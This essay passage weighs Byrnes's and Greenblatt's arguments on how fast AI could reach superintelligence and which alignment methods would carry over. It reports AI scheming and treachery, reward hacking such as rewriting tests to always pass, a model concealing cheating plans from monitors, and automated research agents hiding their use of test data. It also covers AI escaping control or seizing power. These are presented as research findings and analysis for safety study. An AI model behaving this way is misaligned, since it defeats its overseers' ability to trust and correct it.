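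The first step depends on a contrast with LLMs, which quickly acquire useful skills by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks this makes it unclear how to take them far past what people already know. A learner that doesn't imitate has to work everything out for itself. Byrnes's example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without having grown up with a grammatical language, whereas an LLM trained on text without any grammar would not start producing grammatical sentences. He expects a brain-like system to go a long time before anyone finds it useful. But any obstacle that could stop it short of superintelligence should also stop it from doing serious intellectual work that LLMs can't do, so by the time it does such work, those obstacles should be gone.

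After that, according to Byrnes, developers can use improvements that need no new theory. They can add more neurons, run the system faster, make it more curious about ideas and less interested in status, and merge what many copies have learned. In two years, a team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work, and there would be time for 52 training runs in a row if each takes two weeks, as Byrnes expects. At the other extreme, the system might cross both thresholds in the same week, during a single training run.

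The resulting AI would not know everything. Byrnes imagines a million fast copies of John von Neumann who have never heard of cryptocurrency. They spend a day reading and experimenting, which at their speed is months or years of thinking, and end up understanding it better than any human expert.

Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years is an uncalculated guess that relies mainly on his belief that intelligence has a simple core. The first step is easier to assess, because it partly depends on what LLMs can already do. A new method gets attention by doing something LLMs can't, which has become much harder since Byrnes published his argument in June 2025. Each improvement in LLMs delays the point at which a new method looks useful and reduces how much further it must then improve to reach superintelligence. This makes a short gap between the two more likely but less dramatic, because the AI everyone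 else is using would be closer behind.

Investors and rival laboratories may also be watching a new method well before it does anything valuable. Flapping Airplanes, for example, raised $180 million without a system to show. Byrnes himself acknowledges that an early version might make money in robotics.

### Recalcitrance and optimization power

Automated research could also produce a takeoff lasting months, but for a different reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a formula that shows the difference:

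rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress can be fast because the effort is enormous or because the system is easy to improve.

The forecast *AI 2027* relies on enormous effort. Byrnes says it has AI doing millions of person-years of research to cross the gap that he thinks needs no more than 30. Taking three million as an example, the arithmetic looks like this:

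| Case | Research needed | Researchers, human or AI | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper figure | 30 person-years | 15 | 2 years |
| Automated research | 3 million person-years | 1.5 million | 2 years |
| The same research without automation | 3 million person-years | 3,000 | 1,000 years |

The first two cases take equally long, but different things could slow them down. Automated research stalls if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI workforce, which is what *r* is used to judge. In Byrnes's case, 15 people do all the work, so *r* hardly matters. He could be wrong if many problems remain to be solved.

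Byrnes agrees that the AI would eventually become good at AI research, but he thinks this would only shorten the last part of an already short period. He thinks that by the time a system could improve itself in the way Yudkowsky relied on, it would already be better than people at almost everything else.

Takeoff would be fastest if LLMs had already taken over AI research when someone found the compact design. In that case, 10,000 LLMs could do 30 person-years of work in about a day, if they could divide it up. The two-week training runs would then limit the speed of takeoff.

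### Christiano's case for gradual arrival

Greenblatt's objections to Byrnes build on an older argument. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody should build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, providing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one could. Superintelligence would therefore face strong competition when it arrived.

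Christiano called this "slow takeoff", although the changes he had in mind are very fast by ordinary standards. His test is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. He argued that a slow takeoff gives AI a larger effect on the world sooner, because weaker systems matter more. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous in a 2021 comment on the essay.

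*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, says Christiano took over the gradualist position from Hanson but still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

Christiano's argument doesn't refer to LLMs, and Greenblatt thinks much of it applies to any paradigm. But it assumes that a slightly worse version is only slightly less useful. That isn't true of a bridge, which carries no traffic if it stops a meter short of the far bank. Byrnes's first step amounts to saying that a brain-like learner is more like a bridge than like a car with a weak engine, which is still useful.

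Byrnes's other answer is that a gradual takeoff would require an obstacle that is slow to remove. It would have to let the system do impressive things but still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes says he can't see what that obstacle would be. The need for more chips, higher speed or extra copies doesn't qualify, because developers could add them quickly.

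### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt sees the algorithm's inefficiency as an obstacle to a fast takeoff. He expects the first useful version of a brain-like method to need perhaps 1,000 human lifetimes of computation to match top experts, though it would already be better than people at some tasks. Reaching the brain's efficiency would then take time, even for people who understood the basic idea.

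At the middle estimate for a lifetime, 10²⁴ FLOP, this first version would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That is twice the largest published estimate for any training run, but well within reach of a big laboratory. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, as the largest data center by computing power, equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Using 40% of that computing power, it would finish the run in 13 days. A single RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's calculation, would take about 380,000 years.

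Greenblatt expects someone with a big cluster to train an AI that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Experience with LLMs suggests the gap would be longer. A year on the card provides about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so efficiency would have to rise 380,000-fold. That would take more than five years at tenfold a year, Ho's later guess for all LLM training, or about three years at Scher's 60-fold a year. Byrnes would answer that LLM rates are little guide to progress in a different learning method. AI researchers working on the new method would also speed up its progress.

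Greenblatt adds that developers would start using the new method before it was useful on its own. They could combine it with LLMs and give it far more imitation training than any person gets, perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP on the best available data. Both would make a weak early version useful sooner and help it fit into existing trends.

Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. In his example, a device in Alice's brain makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. When Bob says something she doesn't understand, she should ask what he means, but the device would make her parrot him instead, so it would probably make her a worse learner. It is useful to *predict* what Bob would say, but Byrnes considers that a different skill. He also thinks a hybrid with imitation would be no better than an LLM. If so, it wouldn't count against his claim, which covers only what happens after the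 new method overtakes LLMs. He also doesn't expect developers to get far by adding other parts of the brain's design to LLMs, because he thinks the cortex matters most and that LLM researchers already use whatever is helpful in the rest.

Greenblatt replies that LLMs don't merely parrot. Training on miscellaneous code improves their performance in many other settings, and people seem to learn from examples in a similar way. He also points out that the brain's algorithm doesn't have to benefit from imitation directly, as long as developers can find some way to use human data.

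Greenblatt's argument is stronger here. Alice's device is a crude way to use imitation, and engineers could choose others, such as letting the new system consult an LLM when needed, as a person does, without changing how it learns. It is much less certain that such a hybrid would be good enough to matter.

The weak early version might also be too expensive to be worth using. But a commenter on Byrnes's post estimated that a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP would cost about $200,000 in 2025, so a run 1,000 times larger would cost about $200 million. Laboratories already spend more than that on promising ideas, though they would need some reason to think this one was promising. They would presumably want to see results from smaller versions first, and Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about whether a smaller version would show anything.

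### What AlphaGo Zero's training shows

Both use Go as evidence. Byrnes compares brain-like AGI with AlphaZero. He says it took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, and then very little more to become far better than any human.

Greenblatt checked this against the training record of AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero and played only Go. The record uses Elo ratings, in which a player with a 400-point lead should outscore the weaker player by about ten to one. After 15 hours of training, one version of the program had a rating of about 2,400, which Greenblatt equates with roughly the 1,000th-best human player. By hour 40 it had reached about 4,000, somewhat above the best human. After this 1,600-point gain in 25 hours, the program should outscore the program as it was at hour 15 by about 10,000 to one.

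Greenblatt then converted the gain into standard deviations, which measure how far a player is from the average. If there are 100,000 Go players and their skill follows a bell curve, the 1,000th-best is 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the best is 4.3 above. The program therefore gained about 1.9 standard deviations while its training computation increased slightly less than threefold. At that rate, ten times as much computation would give a gain of about four standard deviations.

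He thinks the true figure is lower. Training adjustments usually shrink toward the end of a run, which can make late progress look faster than it is. The network may also have been the wrong size for a short run, and the final, larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have used more computation to reach the same two ratings. He guesses that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, also passed through the human range more slowly. He estimates a gain of two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in Go, but expects only about 1.2 for general AI at the level of top humans.

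Suppose a skilled human is 2 standard deviations above the average and a strongly superhuman player is 7.5 above, as Greenblatt does. The remaining 5.5 would take this much extra computation:

| Gain per tenfold increase in computation | Computation needed for the other 5.5 |
|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times as much |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times as much |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times as much |

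Greenblatt quotes a range of 30 to 300 for Go, and says this is very small in some ways but not in others.

On Byrnes's figures, a small group with a compact design could train a human-level system on its own hardware, but it would have to rent a larger cluster to go much further by training alone. Ten H100s could do the human-level training in about three weeks. The same chips would need a year and a half for 24 times as much training, and 35 years for 560 times as much. Colossus 2 could do even 38,000 times as much in about ten days, or in about 16 months if human-level training took 10²⁴ FLOP instead.

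Byrnes can fairly conclude that a learner can go from strong human play to superhuman play in about a day without any new idea, and that progress does not naturally stop at human level. AlphaGo Zero also supports his view that imitation is unnecessary, because it used no human games and still became stronger than the versions that did.

But Greenblatt can point out that before the one-day run, chess and Go programs had taken many years to get through the human range. People built quite good ones using imitation and human rules of thumb. Anyone following computer Go had plenty of warning that machines were improving, even if AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised many of them.

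Byrnes accepts part of this history. He compares LLMs with the older Go programs and the new paradigm with AlphaGo and its successors, though he warns that the analogy is imperfect. Greenblatt answers that, on this analogy, LLMs would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new paradigm would then take a year or two and a huge amount of computation to beat the best humans. This scenario doesn't look much like a small group developing the new paradigm in a basement.

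Go is also a favorable case for fast learning. The program could play millions of games at electronic speed, and the rules always determined who had won. A general learner may have to wait for a chemical reaction or a customer's reply. Another commenter suggested that AI could spend a long time in the human range because the range is wide, and that a system which learns from people the way people do might slow down once few people could still teach it. AlphaGo Zero learned without human teachers, so its record can't show whether such a system would slow down.

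### How many copies the world's chips could run

Once someone has a human-level system, its influence depends on how many copies can run at once. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates one H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, using the low-precision numbers common in large training runs. Twenty million of them could perform about 4 × 10²² operations per second. If one human-level system needs 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's middle value, the world's chips could run

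4 × 10²² / 10¹⁵ = 40 million copies

A system that needs 1,000 times as much could have only 40,000. The table repeats this calculation for other requirements and for smaller owners.

| FLOP per second for one copy | All AI chips | Colossus 2 | Ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes's upper limit) | 400 million | 22 million | 200 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's middle value) | 40 million | 2.2 million | 20 |
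| 10¹⁷ (Cannell's estimate for GPUs) | 400,000 | 22,000 | None at full speed |
| 10¹⁸ (1,000 times the middle value) | 40,000 | 2,200 | None at full speed |

Byrnes expects existing chips to be enough to run hundreds of millions of copies, which matches the first row. Copies also don't sleep, so 40 million of them running around the clock would work as many hours as 168 million people with 40-hour-a-week jobs.

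These are upper limits because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips by their specifications on paper and includes delivered chips that are not yet running. Most of its estimates are also uncertain by about a factor of two. Epoch AI thinks only about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. If those ran at 40% of their rated speed, they could run 13 million copies instead of 40 million.

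Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. Byrnes now estimates that an adult brain stores at most 100 gigabytes. An H100 has 80, so even one copy of that size would not fit on a chip. If Cannell is right that a brain-sized network has to fetch 10¹⁴ bytes per second from memory, each copy would need about 30 H100s, and 20 million chips could run only about 670,000 copies.

But the stock of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, and two more years at that pace would multiply every number in the "All AI chips" column by nine. Single sites are growing less steadily. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projects that no site will be much bigger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

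No single group would get all of these copies at once. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, enough for 3.4 million copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. To use more, a developer would have to rent chips from other companies, or its AI would have to take them.

The thousandfold difference affects how suddenly the system would reach the rest of the economy. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, one copy needs about 500 H100s. If renting each chip costs $2 an hour, a copy costs $1,000 an hour, and its owner would keep it for very valuable work such as AI research. At 10¹⁵, a copy costs about $1 an hour, less than almost any office worker. Greenblatt's early versions would be expensive, like the first system, so the world would have some time to react as the cost fell. On Byrnes's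 account there would be no expensive stage, so a company could go from a handful of copies to millions as fast as it could rent the chips.

### What people would notice beforehand

The two accounts predict different warnings. The table also includes automated research on LLMs, and the possibility that automated researchers find the compact design.

| Route | Early products | Research speed | Warning outside the developer |
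|---|---|---|---|
| A small team finds a compact design, as Byrnes expects | Few, perhaps some in robotics | No general rise caused by the new method | Toy models and papers that few people take seriously |
| A new method improves gradually, as Greenblatt expects | Expensive systems, often combined with LLMs | Rises at least a year before cheap superintelligence | Large training runs and falling costs |
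| AI automates research on LLMs | LLM products already on sale | Rises as AI takes over more of the work | Reports from laboratories and better models |
| Automated researchers find a compact design | LLM products, then possibly none of the new kind | Rises, then may jump | Faster research, but perhaps no sign of the discovery itself |

The laboratories' reports that AI does more of their research are weak evidence about whether anyone is close to a compact design. Those figures would not include a small team running experiments on ten chips.

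In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives several reasons why the developers might not sell the new system before it became superintelligent. They would not need the revenue, because they would not have to buy many chips. Engineers could spend their time making the AI much better instead of preparing a product. Some developers might hesitate on safety grounds, or because a system that works like a brain might be conscious. Studying the system, turning it into a service and finding customers would also take time.

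These reasons are persuasive if the gap lasts a few months. Over two years, some of the people involved would probably want to make money from the system or show it to someone, and employees change jobs. A leak would warn the outside world, but Byrnes thinks it would also speed up takeoff, since many other groups could train the system as soon as they knew how.

Developers could choose to go slowly. Byrnes thinks this would work only if one group were far ahead, kept the algorithm secret and used its lead for testing. He expects the delay to be months at best.

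Christiano hopes that early AI products would both give warning and leave less for a more powerful newcomer to gain. He argues that well-behaved AI could use up opportunities that a dangerous AI might otherwise exploit to gain power, such as profitable investments that nobody has made and computers that nobody has secured. He and Yudkowsky call these opportunities "free energy".

Byrnes replies that how many easy opportunities remain depends on the ability of whoever is looking for them. After AIs of average human ability had worked for five years, there might be none left for another average AI but plenty for a superintelligence. He thinks splitting the transition into three or five stages wouldn't help much, because at least one stage would still be large enough to give the first system to complete it a decisive advantage.

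Byrnes's reply assumes that the other systems are far less capable. He made it in 2025, when the best LLMs were much weaker than they are now. If LLMs can find and fix most security flaws by the time a compact design works, the new system will have fewer left to exploit. But that would require LLMs to be good at the same things as the new system, and Byrnes expects them to be weakest at working out something unfamiliar, which is what the new system would do best.

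## Which present alignment methods would carry over

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended. Most of today's practical methods grew out of work on LLMs, and each relies on some feature of LLMs that a compact design might lack. Nobody can test them on such a design yet, so the judgments in the table come from reasoning about how the methods work.

The table covers three possible successors: a legible program, a brain-like learner, and an efficient network designed by AI. The network's weights would probably be as hard to read as an LLM's.

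| Method | Feature of LLMs it relies on | Legible program | Brain-like learner | Efficient network designed by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human text and feedback | Humanlike conduct is already there to select from | Not needed if people write the goal directly | Carries over badly | Carries over if the network still learns by imitation |
| Reading written reasoning | The model reasons partly in human language | People read the program's steps instead | Mostly lost | Lost unless the designers keep it |
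| Interpreting weights | The weights stay fixed while people study them | Mostly unnecessary | Tools may work, but findings go out of date | Tools probably work after some adaptation |
| Testing before release | The released system is the one that passed | Works, and people can see why it passed | Weaker, because the system keeps learning | Works if the weights are frozen |
| AI systems as alignment researchers | They are useful before they are dangerous | Could help people check the program | Useful if LLMs reach this level first | The helpers may also be the inventors |

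### Selecting from what people already do

When developers train a text predictor on human ratings, they commonly maximize

score − β × drift

The score comes from a network trained to predict people's ratings. Drift measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original text predictor, and β sets how much drift counts. At the optimum, training has multiplied the odds between two answers by *e*^(*d*/β), where *d* is the difference in their scores. If β is 1, a two-point lead multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 7.4. At the same β, an answer that the text predictor would give once in 10⁵⁰ tries would need a lead of about 115 points to become as likely as a common one. So in practice, the method selects among things the model would already do.

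Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that LLMs get their skill in the same way. He thinks that when an LLM does something clever, 99% of the explanation is that people do it in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with partly invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof. The last column shows how many times each factor doubles the chance of success.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Doublings gained |
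|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Predicting text | 0.1% | 156 |
| Ratings from people or AI | 1% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% | 5 |

Text prediction supplies about 95% of the doublings. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes cited a study that supports this. When a model answers correctly on its first try after reinforcement learning, the original model can usually find the same answer within a thousand tries, so reinforcement learning added only about ten doublings. Byrnes was unsure how far to trust studies from outside the big laboratories. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* thought the finding might fit the first reasoning models but not later ones, which had much more reinforcement learning.

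Doubling the probability of a behavior even ten times could change a model's conduct a great deal, since something it does once in a thousand tries can become something it does nearly every time. So an LLM might get most of its skill from imitation and still lose much of its good behavior in the later stages of training.

### Where a brain-like learner would get its goals

Byrnes says that nothing in the brain turns observations directly into behavior the way text prediction does in an LLM. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns where to get ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. People do copy each other, but they do so because they want to, and Byrnes attributes that desire to inborn social drives.

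A brain-like system without those drives would learn what people want as it learns any other fact, but it would have no reason to care whether they got it. Byrnes expects it to do what alignment researchers call scheming, which means acting kindly while this helps it get what it wants and turning against people when it no longer needs them.

The system's own goals would develop gradually from its reward function, a formula that scores what happens. The human version makes pain bad and food good when a person is hungry. Programmers would have to write the AI's formula, and Byrnes says nobody knows what to write. Simple formulas often have loopholes. One game-playing program learned to pause Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. A system rewarded when its code passes a set of tests might replace them with tests that always pass.

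An alternative is to train a network on human judgments and use its score as the reward, as LLM developers do. Byrnes thinks this works for LLMs because the training is gentle. If developers push an LLM hard toward a high score, it produces strange outputs that the scoring network overrates, such as one word repeated many times. They prevent this by limiting how far training moves the LLM from its starting point. A brain-like learner has no humanlike starting point to stay close to, and with only gentle training it would never learn to do anything useful. Strong training would make it capable, but Byrnes expects it to pursue whatever the score accidentally rewards. Undetected bad behavior would also score as well as good behavior.

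One commenter was more hopeful, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and spam filters and defenses against misuse of LLMs work fairly well. Byrnes replied that people improved these systems by seeing failures and fixing them. That doesn't work if the first serious failure is an AI copying itself out of its developers' control.

He does think the problem has a solution, because people care about each other. He estimates that the genome specifies compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. He is looking for what he calls "non-behaviorist" reward functions, which depend on what the system is thinking as well as what it visibly does.

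The human example is encouraging but limited. Some reward function produces fairly decent people when they grow up among others of similar ability. But many people with ordinary social drives have done terrible things after gaining power, and an AI far more capable than everyone around it would be in a more extreme position.

A readable program would make part of this easier. If its concept of a person's welfare were written down, programmers could connect the goal to that concept and check the connection. They would still have to decide what the goal should be, and a readable goal can have loopholes too.

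### Whether imitation would remain part of training

Greenblatt expects much more to carry over. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that interpretability, control (limiting the harm an untrusted AI can do) and training on human feedback should all transfer. He uses MuZero as his comparison, a DeepMind program that learned games by building its own model of them and planning ahead. He thinks developers could move gradually from LLMs to systems like MuZero, probably by using an LLM as one component.

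Byrnes finds this baffling, because he considers MuZero and LLMs wildly different from an alignment perspective. Greenblatt answers that the change could be gradual and the two could still differ in important ways. Alignment methods could still stop working during a gradual change, but researchers would have time to discover which ones had.

Another commenter proposed adding the dangerous abilities to LLMs one at a time and testing alignment methods at each step. The commenter conceded that the last step would still be frightening, because it would be the first where a failure might be irreversible.

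Byrnes doubts that an LLM can keep learning without losing either its good conduct or the quality of its thinking. In the interview with Liron Shapira, he imagines a data center full of AI scientists, sealed off for a hundred years. They would have to revise much of what they had learned from human text, and they would have no human examples for the new fields they created. They would also need some test for deciding which changes to their weights to keep. Byrnes expects them to become more ruthless over time if they keep whatever gets results, and their thinking to deteriorate if they use some other test.

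A middle option is for the AI scientists to keep changes that both get results and satisfy rules about how those results were obtained, which is roughly how human research works. The rules would have to keep their meaning as the concepts behind them changed, and nobody has shown that conduct learned from human text is stable enough for that.

For an efficient network designed by AI, how much would carry over also depends on whether it learns to act by copying people. If it does, present training methods should still be of some use. If it reads human text only for information, it would be much closer to Byrnes's case. A design chosen because it learns from very little data might do either.

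LLMs are already moving away from pure imitation. *Foom & Doom 2* divides a text predictor's possible behavior into three parts. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 50% is rude or incoherent, 45% is genuinely nice, and 5% is nice only until a chance for betrayal comes along. Human ratings can remove the first part, leaving the other two at 90% and 10%, but they can't change the nine-to-one ratio between them because both look the same to the raters. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards success however the model achieves it, and Byrnes expects this to favor the treacherous part.

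In 2025 Byrnes cited reports that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier LLMs. A commenter replied that Anthropic had noticed Claude 3.7 gaming its tests and that Claude 4 did this much less. By the 2026 interview, Byrnes agreed that laboratories had more or less learned to limit the damage. This is good evidence that developers can reduce misconduct they can see. It is little help in judging the nine-to-one ratio, because a model waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would seem well behaved until it had one.

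### Reading a system's reasoning and its weights

Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for signs of cheating. The reasoning is readable because the models learned to reason from human text. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that when Claude Opus 4.8 tries to misbehave, its reasoning still tends to show it, but warned that this might not be true of future models. Training can also make this evidence less reliable. In 2025 OpenAI found that when it penalized a model for writing down plans to cheat, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plans.

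Automated researchers looking for an efficient design might eliminate written reasoning altogether unless their instructions told them to keep it. If an LLM chooses each text fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000, one fragment carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of 10,000 internal numbers at 16 bits each can carry 160,000 bits. A network that passes such lists from one step to the next can therefore keep far more of its work than one that has to put everything into words. The Tiny Recursive Model already passes its intermediate work between steps as lists of numbers.

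A brain-like learner could talk and might have something like an inner voice, but most of its thinking would probably not be in words. It could answer questions about its plans, but it would choose those answers for their effects, as it does its other actions. A legible program would be better than an LLM in this respect, because people could read the steps that actually produced its decision.

Interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents, depends less on language. Researchers often use probes, which are simple formulas trained to detect a particular concept in that activity. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind and Google used probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. This supports Greenblatt's view that interpretability can transfer to systems that don't imitate people.

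But the researchers knew which chess concepts to look for, and AlphaZero's weights stayed fixed while they looked. With a brain-like learner, they would have to keep checking whether their probes still detected the same thing. For a frozen network designed by AI, the main difficulty would be adapting the tools to an unfamiliar structure. The laboratory's own LLMs might help with this.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

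If an LLM passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its developers can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than one in a thousand similar tests. The calculation assumes that the released model is the same as the tested one and that users will put it in similar situations. The first assumption usually holds for LLMs, since their weights don't change between updates.

Tests before release would not reliably show what a brain-like learner could do afterwards, because it would keep learning. As Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1*, it might fail to understand something during a test and work it out a month later. Developers could freeze its weights after testing and before release. It would then be unable to learn on the job, which is much of the reason for building it, but a frozen system with an expert's skills might still be worth selling. A competitor would then have an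 incentive to release one that could learn.

Checking a sample of the system's work after release would also be harder. Suppose it has spent six months building a company. Its decisions depend on everything it has learned about the customers and staff, so a checker without that knowledge can't easily judge one decision on its own. Byrnes concludes that checking one decision in a thousand would take almost as much work as redoing the whole project. That seems too strong, since auditors and boards do useful work overseeing managers who know more than they do. But they rely on records that other people keep and on managers' fear of punishment, and both safeguards might be weaker with an AI.

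A weaker AI used as the checker would have to learn the same new ideas to follow the stronger system's work, and Byrnes worries that learning them could change the checker's goals too.

One advantage of continual learning is that the reward function can correct the system soon after it misunderstands its goal and acts on the mistake. Byrnes thinks this would correct many of the errors that worry people who study LLMs. It wouldn't help with irreversible actions, such as the system editing its own reward function. Nor would it help if the system deliberately avoided experiences that would change its goals, much as a person might refuse to try an addictive drug.

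### What automated alignment researchers can do so far

LLMs have started to do alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is about whether LLMs could help to align themselves and, eventually, models smarter than people. According to Anthropic, its LLM agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an agent that, with very little human help, reduces LLM faults such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

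The most detailed evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August study behind Anthropic's report. They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read earlier results and proposed a training method.
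2. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agent trained a small LLM for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result and rejected it if the model had become clearly worse at general tasks.
5. The agents shared the score and tried again.

The score for each test was the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed. A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.88 closed 0.48 of a 0.6 gap, or 80%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests by multiplying the shares and taking a root, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero overall.

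The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for exploiting flaws in a stated goal. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents averaged 85%, while ideas from experienced human researchers averaged 20%. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost. At Chen and colleagues' rates of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the training chips, and one person costs $1,200 for eight hours.

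Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on the same ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. So a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least when the faults are easy to measure.

It is less clear how much of this would help with a compact design. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This works only if the model already gives such answers sometimes, as LLMs do because they are trained on human text. The cycle of proposing, training and scoring would carry over more easily, and it would run quickly on a system that takes little compute to train. But it needs a test that detects the fault, and no one has a reliable test for an AI that behaves well until it can safely misbehave.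 *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, as saying that alignment would be one of the easy cases if it only required removing easily detected faults.

Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That test is probably the most useful missing experiment for predicting what would happen in a successor that learns mainly from reward.

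The AI agents that help also need supervision. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others hid their use of test data. Separately, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

### Aligning human-level researchers first

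Some people hope to avoid aligning a superintelligence directly. Developers would first align AI systems about as capable as human researchers, which should be easier, and then have many copies work out how to align the next generation. This plan could fail if a compact design arrives before those systems are good enough to do the research, or before they have had enough time to finish it.

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the plan to have AI help with alignment research fails if the helpers belong to the new paradigm. By the time such a system could contribute, it could more easily invent superintelligence, which would take only a little more experimenting and assembling of parts, while alignment would take difficult conceptual work on problems that hadn't appeared yet. The helper would also need to be aligned already, because a misaligned one would at best try to impress people, and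 people are often impressed by alignment ideas that are wrong.

This objection is weaker for LLM helpers. Byrnes trusts current LLMs reasonably well and is happy for researchers to use them. He doubts that they can do original research, but if they can, they could start on alignment before anyone finds a compact design. They wouldn't need a working system to study, since Byrnes himself works from what neuroscientists know about the brain.

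But LLMs that can do original research could also look for the compact design. Suppose a laboratory splits 10,000 LLM researchers equally between alignment and capabilities. Once they found a promising design, the capabilities group could do Byrnes's 30 person-years of remaining research in about two days, assuming a perfect division of labor and ignoring training time. If aligning the design took 3,000 person-years, an invented figure, the alignment group would need seven months. Moving everyone to alignment would cut this to under four months, but only if the laboratory stopped developing the design and nobody else found it. So even with excellent LLM researchers, alignment work would have to start early or developers would have to wait for it.

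LLM helpers would also have to produce work that people can check. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and others (2026), who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because the people judging the work miss errors. Designing reward functions for a system that doesn't exist is a clear example, since no test can show that a proposal works. Helpers could still reduce the risk by finding flaws in people's proposals, because a person can often check a specific flaw even when nobody can confirm that the whole proposal works.

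### Work that would be useful with or without a new paradigm

Research on reward functions is the most direct preparation for a brain-like learner. Byrnes thinks it should start well before the new method looks important, because there may be little time afterward. This research could also help if he is wrong about LLMs, since they already learn more from rewards than they used to. It would matter least for a legible program with an explicit goal.

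The results would be more useful if programmers could write the reward function themselves. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which shaped inborn drives that then shaped what people want. Byrnes hopes that programmers could choose the drives directly, removing a step at which things can go wrong. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* replied that programmers would probably have to learn the reward function from data, which would restore that step.

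Theory about goals can be useful whatever the AI's design. For example, an AI that wanted a person to have power in the distant future could lock that person up, seize power itself and hand it over later. An AI that wanted the person to keep power *continuously* could not achieve its goal this way, and would presumably accept correction along the way. This difference comes from the AIs' goals, so it applies to programs and networks alike.

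Whether an AI would pass its goals on to a successor also matters for any plan in which AI systems design the next generation. One commenter argued that an AI unwilling to commit murder might still build a successor willing to, while an AI that wanted more people to live would have a reason to give its successor the same goal. Greenblatt thinks an AI with real integrity would pass that integrity on too, especially if people had asked it to.

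Secure environments for running untrusted AI would be useful for all three successors, but they would have to contain a system more capable than those used to test them. Researchers could also find out which present alignment methods depend on imitation by testing them on small systems that learn from reward without any human text. Such systems already exist and cost little to train.

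## What limits on computing power could still do

Governments could give alignment research more time by slowing AI development. Most proposals for doing so would limit the computation used in training. Such limits work best against large trained networks. A compact design might use too little computation for the limits to apply, so some of these proposals would also restrict research on algorithms.

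### Why rules count training computation

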